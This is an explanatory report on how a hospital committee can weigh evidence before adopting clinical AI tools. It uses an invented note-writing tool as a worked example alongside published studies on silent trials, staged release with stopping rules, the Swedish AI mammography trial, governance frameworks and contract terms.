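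Published figures are available for most of this table. *For the record*, a review of note-writing tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, which suggests that reviewers caught nearly 90 per cent of them. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot. In the MedStar simulation of AI-drafted messages, 75 per cent of doctors missed the error. *From authoring to editing*, an article about doctors in training, notes that studies of these tools have mostly measured time and workload. Those studies don't establish that doctors check drafts well, or even that they check them at all.

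When reporters asked about the errors in Ontario, the province's procurement minister replied that humans are still part of the equation (CP24, 2026). They are, but how much they help depends on how many errors they catch and how much time they have. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, editing 50,000 notes a year would take 3,750 hours, which is more than two doctors' full-time work. A hospital that allows one minute per note should not assume that its doctors will catch 70 per cent of the errors.

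The hospital can instead measure how often its doctors catch omissions. Suppose it plants 30 omissions in drafts during a simulated clinic and the doctors catch 21. The estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 51 to 85 per cent. The limit on omissions in the signed notes would then be between about 110 and 370 a year. That range is still wide, but it is based on a test of the hospital's own doctors.

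### Refuse, ask for more or approve a limited trial

The committee could reasonably refuse if the supplier won't define its accuracy score or let the hospital keep any recordings, because nobody could then find the omissions after launch.

It could also ask for more evidence, such as an independent review of 3,000 randomly chosen notes from the current version. If the reviewers found no serious omissions and overlooked none, the upper limit would fall to 50 drafts with serious omissions a year, or 15 signed notes if 70 per cent of those drafts were caught before signing. Someone would also have to test whether notes reach the right record, because the review might not cover that.

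A limited trial makes sense where other safeguards are strong, for example in a clinic with a separate allergy list and a pharmacist who checks every prescription. This follows the advice of Mukundan and colleagues to permit only the use that the evidence supports.

Before it decides, the committee should have the same reviewers check a few hundred notes that its doctors wrote without the tool. If 1 per cent of those notes lack a vital fact, doctors now write 500 defective notes a year, and refusing a tool that might produce 225 would not obviously protect patients. If the doctors' notes are much better, refusal is easier to defend. Either way, the evidence in the folder does not justify using the tool for all 50,000 notes at once.

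### Silent running

Silent running tests a tool on live data without showing staff its outputs, so it can reveal faults that a test on stored data would miss. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) give an example from Toronto in *The silent trial*. Their model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on stored images to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients in late 2020. The model had classed all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including 387 that were not.

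The researchers first suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for this hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, where its AUROC reached 0.91. The clinicians had not seen any of the predictions, so no child had an operation because of the fault.

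Silent trials also show whether a tool gives its results before the doctor chooses a treatment. Even a correct prediction is of little use after that. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials of AI that reads pathology slides. Three institutions used it to test a model that predicts a mutation in lung cancer. The software records each run, so researchers can measure how many eligible cases it finds, how many runs fail and how long the results take.

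For the invented note-writing tool, the hospital could record 2,000 consultations, with patients' consent, while doctors wrote their notes as usual. The tool would also draft notes, which the doctors wouldn't see, and reviewers would compare these drafts with the recordings. If they found no serious omissions, the upper limit on drafts with serious omissions would be 75 a year instead of 750. The consultations would also have the clinic's own accents, interruptions and background noise.

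A silent run can't measure how many omissions doctors would catch, because they never see the drafts. It also can't show whether doctors would come to trust the tool too much, or whether nurses would stop looking for sepsis and wait for an alert. Campanella and colleagues state that their software does not establish a model's safety or clinical effectiveness.

The claim "We ran a silent trial" is also vague. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found no formal guidelines for silent trials, and that some of the trials used measures that were not clinically useful. The committee should ask the same five questions about a silent trial as about any other item of evidence.

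### Staged release with stopping rules

Once the silent run is finished, a few staff can start using the tool. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this order for high-risk uses of language models, with close monitoring and stopping criteria that the organisation sets in advance. If the committee waits until problems appear to set these criteria, it will be under pressure to explain the problems away, because by then the doctors may like the tool and the hospital will have paid for it.

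Suppose six doctors in one clinic use the note-writing tool, and another clinician compares their first 1,000 signed notes with the recordings. At the limit of 225 defective notes a year, these 1,000 would contain 4.5 on average. Suppose the committee would accept 25 a year, which corresponds to an average of 0.5. If λ is the average number, the chance of finding at least two is:

P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

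The same method gives the chances for other rules:

| The trial pauses after | Chance of a pause at 225 a year | Chance of a pause at 25 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 serious omission | 99% | 39% |
| 2 serious omissions | 94% | 9% |
| 3 serious omissions | 83% | 1% |

Pausing after one omission would catch almost every bad tool but also interrupt many acceptable ones. Pausing after two seems a reasonable compromise, although these figures assume that the checker finds every omission. Any death or severe reaction that may involve the tool should stop the trial at once, regardless of the number of omissions.

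Checking every note takes a lot of work, so later stages will need to check samples. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a note-writing tool for two months and produced 7,545 notes. They evaluated 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations and other errors, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. If a random sample of 356 notes contained no serious omissions, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.8 per cent of all notes had one.

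A staged release shows things a silent run cannot, such as how many omissions doctors correct and whether the tool slows down the clinic. It will probably miss harms that occur once in 20,000 notes. It may also end before doctors' attention declines, which may well happen after six months of good drafts. The first volunteers are often keen on the technology, so a later stage should include some reluctant doctors and night shifts.

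### When measured results can carry most of the decision

The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is much stronger evidence than anything in the invented folder. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

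The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but that were detected before the next screening or within two years. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
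| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This evidence holds up well under the committee's five questions. It bears directly on the main hazard, a missed cancer. The trial tested radiologists and AI together in a working screening programme, and a two-year follow-up could detect many of the cancers that both had missed. The researchers had also decided in advance that the tool would fail if they couldn't rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent above the standard rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the tool passed narrowly.

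The trial also had an earlier safety check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, which was reassuring because detection had not fallen. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading work with AI.

For a Swedish programme with the same equipment and similar radiologists, these results could provide most of the evidence needed for approval, but several matters still need judgement. The trial's design tolerated a possible increase of up to 20 per cent in interval cancers, and setting that limit required a decision about how much risk women should bear for the system's benefits. Ecancer reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12 per cent, but the confidence interval includes the possibility of no reduction.

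The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of it comes from finding cancers that would not have come to light within two years. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with no fall in interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78 per cent. Doctors may now be able to treat many of the extra cancers earlier, but some might never have harmed the woman. Later screening rounds should help to show how many.

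The researchers list other limits. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and it did not collect data on ethnicity. The NHS has started inviting women to its own trial, in which nearly 700,000 are due to take part over three years at 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The ISRCTN registry's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* shows that each centre will use one of several approved AI tools, chosen at random. The trial will compare standard reading with reading in which AI either checks the images after the experts or sorts them first. This design should show whether the benefit depends on the product or on how radiologists use it.

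A randomised trial can still measure the wrong outcome. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a trial in which AI summaries save doctors time. That result would not show that the summaries preserve the facts a later doctor needs. Most research on note-writing tools has this weakness.

### How published frameworks compare

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, in which an institution states the claim it will rely on, explains why the evidence supports that claim for the people and setting involved, and says when it would stop relying on it. Several of the questions match the committee's five, but the document starts from a claim instead of a hazard. That makes it good for exposing an undefined claim of "98.5 per cent accuracy". It may be worse at finding dangers that nobody has made a claim about, such as notes in the wrong record, so a hospital could use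 both the Validity Case and the committee's questions. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs testing and that a completed template alone provides no assurance.

*From principles to practice* (*BMJ Digital Health and AI*, September 2026) is more practical. Its supplement, the *AI healthcare governance framework*, sets out who should review a tool, depending on whether the organisation's digital capacity is mature, developing or limited. It also has a long checklist and a template for a register of approved tools. High-risk tools get a review 3, 6 and 12 months after launch and then every year. Moderate-risk tools get one at 6 and 12 months and then every two years. Incidents, complaints and major updates can trigger an earlier review.

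The framework's definitions could understate the risk of a note-writing tool. Under the framework, a tool that "informs care but requires clinician judgment" is an example of moderate risk. The note-writing tool would probably count as moderate risk because a doctor reviews each draft, although nobody has shown that this review works. If the tool's defect rate were the highest consistent with the 200 transcripts, about 112 defective notes could enter the record before the first scheduled review of the tool at six months. The committee should therefore set the risk level by the worst plausible harm if the safeguards fail.

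The team proposing the tool also completes the checklist. The team could use a single supplier test to answer the questions about performance, validation and thresholds, so the committee would still have to ask where each answer came from.

Both are more complete than most earlier frameworks. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* examined 77 frameworks and found that only 10 covered principles, assessment methods, the stages of a tool's life and an oversight mechanism, and only 15 included any oversight mechanism, such as a committee. Ko (2026), a physician in Taiwan, adds that predictive and generative tools need different controls. A sepsis model needs checks on its threshold and the number of alerts, while a note-writing tool needs version control, human verification and limits on what it can write into the record.

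### Is this too slow and inconsistent?

A hospital manager could object that nobody has time to ask five questions about every document for every hazard. Two committees might also reach different decisions from the same folder, which would be unfair to suppliers and confusing for staff. A national pass mark would be quicker and treat everyone alike.

The objection that safety officers lack time is strong if every tool gets the same treatment, but weaker if review time depends on risk. The English survey suggests there are roughly 80 deployments for each full-time safety officer, so spending ten days on each would take 800 days. Suppose instead that 60 are low-risk and need an hour each, 15 need a day each and 5 need ten days each. The total is then about 73 working days, which leaves time for monitoring. The officer could misjudge which five need the most attention, so a colleague should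 check a few of the tools marked low-risk.

Inconsistency between committees is harder to answer. Some differences are justified, because a clinic with a pharmacist can accept a tool that a clinic without one should refuse. Others depend only on who attended the meeting. Committees can reduce this second kind by agreeing on acceptable limits before they see the results and by sharing their written reasons with other hospitals. Mukundan and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether assessors are consistent. A national pass mark would help with questions that are the same everywhere, but it could not replace local judgment on the rest.

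### Putting the decision into the contract

A committee can attach conditions to its approval, but the supplier has to meet them only if they are in the contract. The hospital needs access to the recordings, drafts, edits and version numbers for long enough to investigate a complaint. It should also be able to list every note that a given version of the software produced. Otherwise, when someone finds a fault in that version, staff won't know which patients' records to correct.

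The contract should also set a notice period for updates, perhaps 30 days, so that the hospital has time to run its tests. If the new version fails, the contract should let the hospital keep the old one for a while. An urgent security fix may have to be installed sooner and tested immediately afterwards.

To allow independent sampling, the contract should let the hospital choose notes at random and have people with no stake in the product check them. It should also let the hospital share the results with other hospitals. Suppliers may resist sharing because a poor result could reduce their sales, but without it each hospital would have to discover the same fault for itself.

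A named person should have the right to suspend the tool at once, without a penalty and without having to prove that it caused harm. The contract can include the stopping rule from the trial, so that nobody has to argue about what justifies suspending the tool. The hospital also has to be able to manage without it. If the hospital has filled the time saved with extra appointments, doctors may have no time to write their own notes, and the named person will hesitate to suspend the tool.

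A single clinic has little power to demand such terms from a large supplier. A central buyer has more. Supply Ontario, for example, gave points to vendors that accepted its standard contract. But someone also has to enforce the terms. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, 11 of the 20 approved vendors in Ontario had not submitted required third-party reports or a security certificate, and five had not submitted required threat or privacy assessments. A contract can prevent this by barring use of the tool until the hospital has received and read every required document.
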